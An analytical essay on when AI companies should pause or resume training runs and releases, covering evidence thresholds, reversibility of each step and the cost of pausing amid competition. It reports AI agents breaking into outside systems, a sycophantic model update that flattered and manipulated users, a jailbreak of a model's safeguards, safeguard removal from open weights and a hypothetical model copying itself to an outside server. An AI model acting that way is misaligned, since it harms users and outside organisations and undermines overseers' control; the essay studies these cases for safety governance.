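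One possible argument is that stopping and starting themselves cost money. Halting a run loses recent work, and restarting it takes time. Suppose each change costs $10 million, each week's pause costs $50 million, and the company decides week by week. Halting a run then costs $60 million, so the threshold for stopping rises to 1.2%. Restarting saves only $40 million, so it is worth doing only if the danger is below 0.8%. Between 0.8% and 1.2%, the company should leave things as they are. *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) describes a similar range for firms deciding how much to invest, in which the best choice is to do nothing. Switching costs therefore produce two thresholds, but they make it harder to stop as well as to restart.

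An alarm is also evidence of danger. Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of dangerous runs and 3% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 runs, the alarm would go off in 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 2,997 of the 99,900 harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance of danger is therefore 90 in 3,087, or 2.9%. That is above 1%, so the run should stop. It should also stay stopped if nobody learns anything more, because a week without incidents while the chips are switched off leaves the estimate at 2.9%.

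Now suppose the company gives the model a test that 95% of harmless models pass and only 30% of dangerous ones do. If the model passes, the chance of danger falls to 0.9% and the run can resume. But if dangerous models often recognise the test and 60% of them pass, the same result lowers the estimate only to 1.9%, and the run should stay paused. The same 1% threshold applies before and after the alarm. The company needs a test to restart the run, though it needed none to continue before the alarm, because the alarm raised the estimated chance of danger above that threshold.

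Lack of time is another reason to have two thresholds. At two in the morning, the engineer can stop the model for the night and find out more without abandoning the run. If a one-night pause costs $2 million and gives investigators a chance to avert half the harm, its threshold is 0.04%. Abandoning the run for good might cost $500 million but avert all the harm, so its threshold is 5%. Between 0.04% and 5%, the company should pause and investigate.

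Doctors face the same three-way choice. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one threshold above which a doctor should test and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. A yes-or-no alarm cannot serve both decisions. Zhu and colleagues found a related advantage in weather forecasting when they compared single forecasts with a set of 14 that yields a probability. For forecasts five days ahead, virtually all users did better with the set, partly because each could act at a threshold that suited their own costs.

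This argument strongly supports making it easy to stop, but it does not support making it hard to restart. Once the investigators have run every useful check, they learn little from another week, so *r* falls and the threshold for continuing the pause rises. If the estimate is still 2% by then, the calculation favours resuming, because 2% is too low to justify abandoning the run.

Bias is the strongest reason for a stricter standard at the restart. By the time a company considers restarting, the people who want the run to continue have had days to build their case, and a launch date may depend on restarting. If their estimates are typically four times too low, the true danger is 2% when they report 0.5%. To keep the true danger below 1%, the company could restart only when they report less than 0.25%. An engineer who stops a run at night usually gains nothing by exaggerating the danger, so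 the threshold for stopping needs no such correction.

However, a fixed margin is a crude remedy, because it penalises people who estimate honestly and others can cancel it out by lowering their figures further. An engineer who has raised an alarm may also be reluctant to admit that it was false, which biases her estimate upward. If people with no stake in the run made the estimate, that would address the cause of the bias and let the company use a single threshold.

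### When stopping becomes dangerous

In all these examples, a pause loses only money and time. For pilots, stopping can kill people, and they raise their threshold for stopping as the danger grows. A crew can abandon a take-off and brake, which pilots call a rejected take-off. For each take-off, crews calculate V1, the highest speed at which they can begin to stop and still be sure of staying on the runway.

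Well below V1, pilots stop for almost anything significant. ICAO's *Takeoff Safety*, a set of training slides, lists eight reasons to reject a take-off at low speed, including an unusual noise, a burst tyre and a system failure. At high speed it lists only two: an engine failure or fire, and an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly. *Rejected Takeoff*, an article in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, puts the change at usually 80 or 100 knots. Many modern aircraft also suppress non-critical warnings above a certain speed, so that pilots don't see evidence too weak to act on.

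After V1, pilots should continue unless they have reason to believe that the aircraft cannot fly safely, because stopping at high speed is more dangerous. FAA's *Takeoff Safety*, a guide from the US aviation regulator, estimates that crews reject about one take-off in 3,000. More than three-quarters of these stops begin at 80 knots or less and almost never end in an accident. About 2% begin above 120 knots, but these account for most of the cases in which an aircraft runs off the end of the runway.

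The FAA guide counted 97 such accidents and serious incidents up to 2003. In 55% of them the crew began to stop after V1, and in about 52% the aircraft could probably have taken off and landed safely. In one case a cockpit window opened four knots past V1. The crew stopped, and the aircraft ran off the runway, hit a fence and caught fire. The guide acknowledges that nobody can be certain what would have happened if the crews had continued, and that the analysts, unlike the crews, did not have to decide in a few seconds. Even so, many of these stops appear to have done more harm than the faults that prompted them.

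The evidence threshold formula accounts for this through *D*. Suppose stopping at 60 knots costs $10,000 in delays and would certainly prevent a $500 million crash. The threshold is then 0.002%, so almost any fault is worth stopping for. Now suppose the aircraft is past V1 on a short runway, and stopping has a one in five chance of causing an equally costly crash. The expected cost of stopping is $100 million and the threshold is 20%. The chance of a crash after a burst tyre would rarely reach 20%, but it would exceed 20% if the aircraft could not lift off, which is why pilots keep that one exception.

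Pilots must also decide before V1. The FAA guide warns against calling it the "decision speed", because a crew that starts deciding at V1 will be past it by the time it brakes. A heavy jet near V1 covers 200 to 300 feet a second, so a delay of a second or two uses up several hundred feet of runway. Crews therefore agree before the takeoff roll on the reasons for stopping.

Most AI work resembles the low-speed part of a take-off, since engineers can resume a paused run from a checkpoint and the pause itself injures nobody. Publishing the weights resembles passing V1 in a different way, because a later stop does little harm but also prevents almost nothing, as *r* is close to zero. Pilots can calculate V1 from the aircraft's weight and the runway, and the FAA guide draws on some 430 million take-offs, but nobody can yet calculate the point at which stopping an AI model becomes riskier than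 letting it run.

### When the possible harm is enormous

A critic could object that the formula would seem to rule out every training run. Some people fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. If a company puts the possible loss at $1,000 trillion and leaves the other figures as they were, the threshold falls to one in ten million, and nobody can show that the risk is lower than that.

One reply is that the formula counts only the harm that a particular pause would avert. The fear that some AI system may eventually escape human control applies to every run, and halting one run for a week does almost nothing to reduce that risk. If *L* is 100,000 times larger but *r* is 100,000 times smaller, the threshold stays at 1%. But a very low threshold is right when the evidence is specific to the run. For example, if there are signs in the logs that the model is copying itself to an outside server,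 cutting it off may avert a large share of the loss.

Stopping may also carry a small risk of the same catastrophe, for instance by interrupting people who use the model to defend computer systems or by giving the lead to a less careful rival. If a stop raises the chance of catastrophe by *e*, its expected loss includes *eL*, and the threshold becomes *D*/(*rL*) + *e*/*r*. As *L* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second does not change. With *e* at 0.1% and *r* at 0.5, the threshold never falls below 0.2%, however large *L* is. The main disagreement is therefore over the size of *e*. It is probably close to zero for one night's pause and could be much larger for a halt of several years, so a very large *L* supports brief pauses more strongly than long ones.

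Constant stopping may also make people less willing to respond to alarms. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds to the weather forecasters' formula the probability that people will act on a warning. If false alarms lower that probability, a needless warning both wastes precautions and weakens the next real warning, which is a reason to set the threshold for warnings somewhat higher than the plain formula does. An AI company has an advantage over a weather service because it can cut off a model whether or not anyone believes the alarm. But it still depends on people to investigate, and staff who have looked into 50 harmless alerts may not look closely at the next one.

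## How reversible are the steps in building and releasing an AI model?

An AI company can undo some decisions within hours but can never undo others. From most to least reversible, the main steps are training a model, using it inside the company, offering it to the public through the company's own servers, publishing its weights, and publishing the methods behind it. Theft of the weights is also among the least reversible events, although the company doesn't choose it.

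To undo a step, a company has to end the activity and then repair any damage it has already caused. Ending the activity is usually quicker.

### Pausing a training run

Engineers routinely stop and resume large training runs because hardware fails. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on recovering from these failures, puts the average time before a typical AI chip breaks down at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about ten years. A cluster of 50,000 such chips would lose one roughly every two hours.

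Records of these failures show how much time a deliberate pause could waste. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) followed 55 days of training on a cluster of 504 chips. The 23 failures in its tally wasted 22.6 hours of work, about an hour each on average and less than 2% of the 55 days. Reloading the checkpoint after a failure took another 33 minutes. A deliberate pause can waste less, since engineers can save a checkpoint just before they stop.

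Getting back to full speed takes a little longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 22-day run on 6,144 chips. After a restart, the run typically took 34 minutes to regain 90% of its normal speed and 50 minutes to regain 95%. In reinforcement learning, a fault can also destroy some of the model's practice attempts. Beam's engineers reduced these losses but did not eliminate them. Recovery may be slower on the largest clusters, which are far bigger than these.

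The larger cost is the idle computers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a SpaceX stock-market filing which states that Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month, or about $41 million a day, for computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centres. If all that capacity stood idle, a two-week pause would waste $575 million in rent, and a seven-hour halt like the one in the night-duty engineer's case would waste $12 million. If the run used a tenth of the capacity, the seven-hour halt would waste $1.2 million.

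Construction costs give a lower figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion to build for each gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If the hardware lasts five years and everything else lasts 15, that comes to $19 million a day per gigawatt, before electricity, staff and interest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site it tracks at just over a gigawatt. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the rent covers capacity at two sites and presumably includes the owner's profit, but both suggest that a company would lose tens of millions of dollars a day if one of the largest facilities stood idle.

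But the chips don't have to sit idle. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned for tenfold annual growth but grew 80-fold in early 2026, which left it short of computing power and forced it to limit customers' usage. A company this short of computing power could use the chips from a paused run to serve customers, and would lose only the difference in value between the two uses. This works less well if the company paused because the cluster is insecure, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

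### Withdrawing a model from internal use

Cutting off a model that employees use can be as quick as halting a training run, but the work the model has already done remains. Engineers can review the code it wrote and remove anything suspect, if they know which parts it wrote. If the company has already trained another model on its output, withdrawing the first model does not change the second.

Damage an agent does in someone else's systems is harder to repair because the company has no control there. OpenAI could shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but Hugging Face still had to deal with the break-in. Meta had a smaller case the same summer. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the office of US Rep. Lieu, describes Meta's disclosure that a model in development had hacked an outside organisation's system.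 An independent company testing the model had set up the test wrongly and left the model with internet access.

After a break-in like this, the victim has to find out what the agent read, copied and changed. The victim can replace stolen passwords and restore altered files, but nobody can make copied data secret again. Both models were still in testing, so a company may cause lasting harm to outsiders before any employee uses the model for ordinary work.

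Internal use of a model is close to fully reversible when agents stay inside their limits, and much less so when they have passwords and an internet connection. If an agent can reach only a sealed copy of a system, the company can delete the copy and start again. OpenAI designed its stricter controls of August 2026 so that a breach of one job would not, by itself, give a model unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks.

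### Rolling back a public release

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can replace a model for all its users at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew a model update. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored its use over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new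 faults.

The full reversal took a day, but the staff needed about three days to decide it was necessary. OpenAI could not take back the conversations people had in the meantime, and it listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its concerns.

OpenAI had also had a chance to stop the update before launch. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the formal evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It later called this "the wrong call" and committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour even when the evidence is a matter of judgement. This lower evidence threshold for stopping a launch may be sensible, but OpenAI gives no figure for how often testers have had the same feeling about an update that turned out to be harmless.

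### Withdrawing a model that people rely on

Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether proved harder than rolling back an update. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several older models from ChatGPT without a notice period (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). It moved existing conversations to a version of GPT-5. Many users complained, and the next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. By 12 August all of them had it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. He admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of the model's qualities mattered to people (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

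*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13% described practical dependence, such as a working routine built around the model, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. One user called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". People who post under a protest hashtag already care a great deal, so these shares can't be generalised to all ChatGPT users. OpenAI (2026) reported that by January only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

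OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported a second user revolt. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, examined 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that, for users, a newer version doesn't necessarily replace an older one. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original ChatGPT, so people had plenty of time to build habits around it.

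A public release seems to become less reversible the longer it lasts. Nobody depends on a new model on launch day, but after a year its withdrawal may disrupt people's work or emotional lives. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. The protest over GPT-4o partly supports this, since it delayed the model's retirement by six months but did not prevent it. However, OpenAI was replacing an old product, and a company that had found a serious danger might have gone ahead with the withdrawal in August despite the protest.

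### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

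Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested other models, many less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension prevented very little, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it also gave the government its reasons and stated that government researchers had found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

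The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and public access returned on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

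After the government and Anthropic ended the suspension, customers got back a slightly more restricted product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and those went to an older model instead. For the first week, subscribers on most plans could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance.

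The three days before the suspension could not be undone either, so users kept whatever they had obtained from the model. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it could look for misuse afterwards. Such records don't reverse harm, but they help a company find out what there is to repair. A developer has no such records when people run a model on their own computers.

### Publishing the weights

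On 11 July 2025, about a week before OpenAI planned to launch its first open-weight language model in years, Altman postponed the release for further safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Anyone would be able to download the model's weights, and Gizmodo quotes him as saying that once they are out, "they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the research, made the same point in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025): "This one can't be deprecated." OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on 5 August, according to Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025). The delay lasted less than a month, and OpenAI could have extended it if the tests had found a danger.

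Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can train the model further, so tests of the original version don't show what a modified version could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers addressed this problem by acting as a skilled attacker with a large computing budget. They removed the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and computer security.

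The modified model performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which had not reached the "High" danger level in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" either, even after this extra training. The company also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another published model already scored at or near the same level.

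After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Wallace and colleagues note that earlier researchers had removed the safeguards of other open-weight models too, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several more studies of safeguards that weaken or collapse after further training. On current evidence, a developer therefore has little reason to count on refusals once the weights are public. It is safer to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and to base the decision to release on what the model can do without them.

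OpenAI reasoned in this way, and gave extra weight to how much harm gpt-oss would add to what existing models already made possible, because it would have few ways to intervene after release. But if every developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, each release can look acceptable by this comparison while the total danger keeps rising, and nobody can withdraw the earlier models. The researchers also didn't give the rival models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and slightly overstated the danger gpt-oss added, which errs on the side of caution.

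### Published methods and stolen weights

A published method is at least as hard to take back as published weights, and it can spread further. Newer models will eventually surpass the model whose weights were published, but a method for making models more capable can work on those newer models too. However, using a method requires data, skilled people and computers, whereas someone who downloads weights already has a working model.

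Developers can limit the danger by publishing only part of a method. Wallace and colleagues considered whether their paper might help attackers, and decided that the benefits of openness outweighed the risk because they shared only general details. They also kept the modified weights private. Other researchers could learn about the tests and their results, while an attacker would still have to do most of the work. Partial publication is also more reversible than full publication, because developers can publish more later.

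Theft of a model's weights is worse than publication in some respects. A company can test weights before deciding whether to publish them, but a thief may take a model that nobody has finished testing, or one that the company never intended to release. The company may not know who has the copy, or that a copy exists. Theft of Astra, with its possibly critical cyberattack abilities, would have been much more serious than the release of gpt-oss. But fewer people might end up using a stolen model, because the thief might keep it secret and would need expensive computers to run a very large one.

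A pause can also fail if someone steals the checkpoint, so a company that halts a dangerous training run should secure the checkpoint, or delete it if nobody intends to resume.

### Is pausing always the reversible choice?

A one-night halt is almost fully reversible, but longer pauses, and pauses after a launch, can do damage that resuming does not repair.

During a pause, researchers who can't run their experiments may take jobs elsewhere, and the company may not get them back. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* mentions several departures from OpenAI's safety teams around the time of its August 2026 pause, including its head of ethics. It doesn't attribute the departures to the pause, and safety researchers seem more likely to leave a company that refuses to pause than one that pauses. The worry is plausible for a halt of many months, but these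 departures are not evidence for it.

A launch window can also expire, because an AI model is valuable for a limited time before a better one replaces it. If a model would have been the default for 451 days, as GPT-4o was, and its successor arrives on schedule, a two-week delay takes away 3% of its useful life. If it would have been the default for only three months, the same delay takes away 15%. A delay may also let a rival win customers who don't come back. These losses are limited, and a company can estimate them in advance.

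Users who depend on a service may suffer the most, and they have no say in the decision. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people when Anthropic suspended it. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised companies to check how far their business tools relied on AI models and to plan for interruptions. Suspending a model can also weaken computer security, because defenders lose a tool they use to find flaws. Anthropic did not claim that any attack succeeded because of the 18-day suspension, but the harm from a successful attack would have been as irreversible as any harm from the model.

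Pausing does the least damage before launch, when nobody outside the company relies on the model. After launch, a company can reduce the damage by keeping an older model available, as Anthropic did, and by giving notice when the danger allows. It can also restrict only the dangerous use. Blocking one type of request for a week does much less harm than switching off the whole service, and is the better choice if it averts most of the danger.

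### How strict the rule for proceeding should be

A company can use a less strict rule for proceeding when stopping later would still prevent most of the harm. If stopping later would prevent almost none of it, the company has to resolve its doubts before proceeding, and it has more reason to wait and learn more. The last column of the table applies this reasoning and does not describe any company's policy.

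| Step | Time to undo | What remains | Strictness for proceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Seconds or minutes to halt; an hour or two to resume and regain speed | Cost of idle computers; a checkpoint that somebody could steal | Light: one accountable leader, with monitoring from the start; stricter if the model can use outside tools |
| Use inside the company | Seconds or minutes to cut off access | Code and data the model produced; anything its agents did in outside systems | Moderate: an approved safety case and proven isolation |
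| Public access through the company's servers | Hours for a partial fix; about a day for a rollback | Past conversations and misuse; users who depend on the model | Strict: agreement from reviewers outside the product team, and a tested way to restore the previous version |
| Published weights | Never | Every downloaded copy, including those with the safeguards removed | Very strict: wide agreement, worst-case tests and time for objections |
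| Published methods | Never | Knowledge that may work on other developers' models | Very strict for methods that add dangerous abilities; ordinary review for the rest |
| Stolen weights | Never, in practice | Copies in unknown hands, possibly of an untested model | No decision to make; the company should secure its servers before it saves the first checkpoint |

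## What does a pause cost when rivals keep going?

A company can roughly estimate what its idle computers cost during a pause, but the lead it may lose to rivals is harder to value. A pause could increase the risk to everyone if it lets a less careful rival overtake the company, even when the danger that prompted the pause was real. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because of this worry.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

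Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the framework, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

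Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused while others kept training and releasing models without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The paused company would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to commit alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

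Anthropic now promises to delay its work in only two situations, and both depend on its competitors:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead. It has built, or will soon build, a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay for as long as it takes to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
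- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The argument about lone pauses describes a close race against a careless rival, and neither situation fits that. Anthropic does not promise to delay in such a race. It also decides for itself which situation it is in, and expects it will often lack the information to be sure.

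Anthropic (2026) clarified in the April entry of its policy log that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, keeps the argument against pausing alone almost word for word. But without a duty to pause, its leaders have to make the choice each time, perhaps with a rival close behind and a launch date near. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

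Besides stopping dangerous models, the promise was meant to get developers to work urgently on safeguards, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea of these policies with METR in 2023. A pledge to pause creates that urgency because a company that is late with its safeguards loses time. If the pledge lapses whenever rivals are close, a late company loses much less.

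### How much risk a lone pause adds

The evidence threshold formula already accounts for this objection. When the possible harm is enormous, the threshold is close to *e*/*r*, where *e* is the risk that the stop adds and *r* is the share of the harm it averts. For a pause that rivals don't join, *e* depends on how much the pause raises the chance that a rival builds the first very dangerous model, and on how much riskier that model would be in the rival's hands.

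Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the careful company gets there first and 10% if the rival does. A two-week pause might make the rival two percentage points more likely to be first, which adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk (2% of the five-point difference). If pausing averts half the harm, the company should stop when it puts the chance of danger above 0.2%. A six-month pause might make the rival 60 points more likely to be first, which adds three points to the risk and raises the threshold to 6%. A 2% chance of danger would therefore justify the short pause but not the long one.

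These figures are invented, and the gap between 5% and 10% matters most. If the rival is just as careful, a pause of any length adds nothing to the risk. Most companies probably think they are the more careful one. If two companies keep going because each considers the other less careful, at least one is wrong.

Opponents of a general pause also argue that computer chips would keep improving while training stood still, so developers could build much stronger models as soon as the pause ended. A sudden jump would leave them less time to notice and fix problems. If the chip performance that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it would be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause, but only about 1% higher after two weeks. The same opponents expect a pause to drive research underground or into countries with looser rules, which also seems unlikely to happen within two weeks.

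### How many stops can a lead pay for?

A company that is four months (about 122 days) ahead of its nearest rival could make eight two-week stops and stay ahead, if each stop delays its next model by the full two weeks. A ninth would put it behind. If it wants to keep two months of its lead, it could make only four.

False stops use up the lead as quickly as justified ones. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each alarm has a 2% chance of being real. If the company stops for two weeks at every alarm, there is an 85% chance that all eight stops are false and that it has used up its lead without preventing anything. The competition objection is convincing in this case.

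However, the same lead would cover 122 one-day stops, or more than 400 seven-hour stops like the one in the night-duty engineer's case. The company can therefore stop briefly for every alarm and extend the stop only when doubts remain. Suppose it receives 50 alarms, one of them real, and stops for at least a day each time. If the first day's checks clear 45 of the 49 false alarms, the other five stops, including the one for the real alarm, last the full two weeks. The total delay is 45 plus 70, or 115 days, about as long as eight two-week stops.

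In one respect, the example overstates what a company loses by stopping, because halting one run delays the next model only if other work depends on that run. But a company can't know exactly how far ahead it is, since rivals don't announce every model they are training.

The same arithmetic gives moderate losses for the pauses of 2026. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer and 11-day pause in the autumn add up to 25 days, about a fifth of a four-month lead. Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training is about a third. The actual losses could have been smaller, because neither company stopped all its work.

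A lead makes the world safer only if the company uses the time, for example to test a model longer or repair its safeguards. A company that never stops builds the dangerous model four months before its rival would have. Anthropic's policy reflects this by committing the company to delay when it is clearly ahead. Competition is therefore a good reason to limit how long a pause lasts, but a poor reason to make it hard for one person to stop a run overnight.

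### Staff who leave during a pause

A longer pause may also strengthen rivals if staff leave to join them. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online forum post, argues that the people who build the most capable models have the most to lose from a pause. They have high status inside the company and know how to build such models. If they join a competitor, the paused company loses time and skills, and the competitor speeds up. Leaders who expect this have a strong reason never to pause. The post compares the likely reaction to the staff revolt at OpenAI after Altman's dismissal, though its author admits to knowing almost nothing about how these companies govern themselves.

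The post recommends warning staff early, planning what each of them would do during a pause, and offering paid leave, for several years if necessary. One reader added that companies should pay employees mainly in money, because a pause would greatly reduce the value of a share in future profits.

Other readers disagreed about how serious the problem is. One pointed out that software companies often move many people between teams. Those who keep the servers running or clean the data could keep doing much the same work, and good researchers probably already have ideas for safety projects. A more pessimistic reader thought that paying experts to stay away from rivals would work only until thousands of newcomers learned the same skills.

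Few people would change jobs over a two-week stop, but frequent short stops could still wear down researchers' patience, especially if most turned out to be false alarms.

### Pausing together

If all the leading developers pause at once, none of them falls behind another. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed a way to arrange this in 2023. Their scheme has five steps:

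1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models it has already released and holds back related research papers.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer seals off the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
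5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this stricter than the threshold for pausing, for instance by requiring the model to pass harder and more varied tests.

Alaga and Schuett want joint pauses to be rare because each one disrupts so many companies. They would require much stronger evidence for a joint pause than a single company needs to halt a run overnight. A joint pause can't replace quick stops inside each company, but it could follow such a stop if an investigation confirmed a serious danger.

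They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who can enforce it:

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who decides when to resume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure after developers publish test results | Each developer | Nobody can enforce it |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers, with financial penalties | The developers together | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on; the contract may break competition law |
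| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor, who tests all their models | The auditor | Developers may not trust one auditor with so much power |
| Pausing requirements | A law that a regulator enforces | The regulator | Laws take time to pass, and companies may lobby to weaken them |

Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor in the near term and think the law should eventually require pauses. They consider voluntary pausing the easiest to arrange but the least desirable.

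The main legal obstacle is antitrust law, which prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. This could include an agreement between rivals to stop developing their products. Alaga and Schuett cite Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States, where courts may not accept a scheme's public benefits as a defence. They suggest that each developer could promise to pause without discussing it with the others, and that an auditor could tell competitors about a failed test so that they need not talk to each other directly.

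Separate promises to pause might avoid an illegal agreement, but they give each company less assurance that the others will stop too, which is the main advantage of a joint pause. An auditor who can inspect everyone's models preserves more of that assurance. Alaga and Schuett say they are not antitrust experts and advise developers to consult specialist lawyers and the regulators.

Companies could also abuse the scheme. A leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might do so to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose countering this by making the tests transparent and giving employees a way to report manipulation.

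They also considered whether Chinese companies would catch up while American ones paused, and thought the worry was exaggerated. They expected pauses to be too short to matter, US export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips, and Chinese companies to have less incentive to build the most advanced models. The last reason looks weaker now, since Axios reported in 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap, but the point about short pauses still holds.

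### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces it in full. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole field, without asking anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

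Signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and, by one count, nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees. So some of the people a company would least like to lose may accept a slowdown, at least if it applies to everyone. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone, and his colleague Geoff Penington expected antitrust problems. Yet OpenAI did pause part of its training alone for two weeks that summer, though competition may well prevent a pause of six months.

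*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), separates what one company can do alone from what needs cooperation. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, but limiting the pace of progress would require coordination, first among companies in democracies and then between governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

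The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the co-founder's proposal that companies voluntarily set standards together while they wait for laws. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He also claimed that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. The two statements are compatible if he was rejecting a general halt but not a delay that a company's lead is large enough to absorb.

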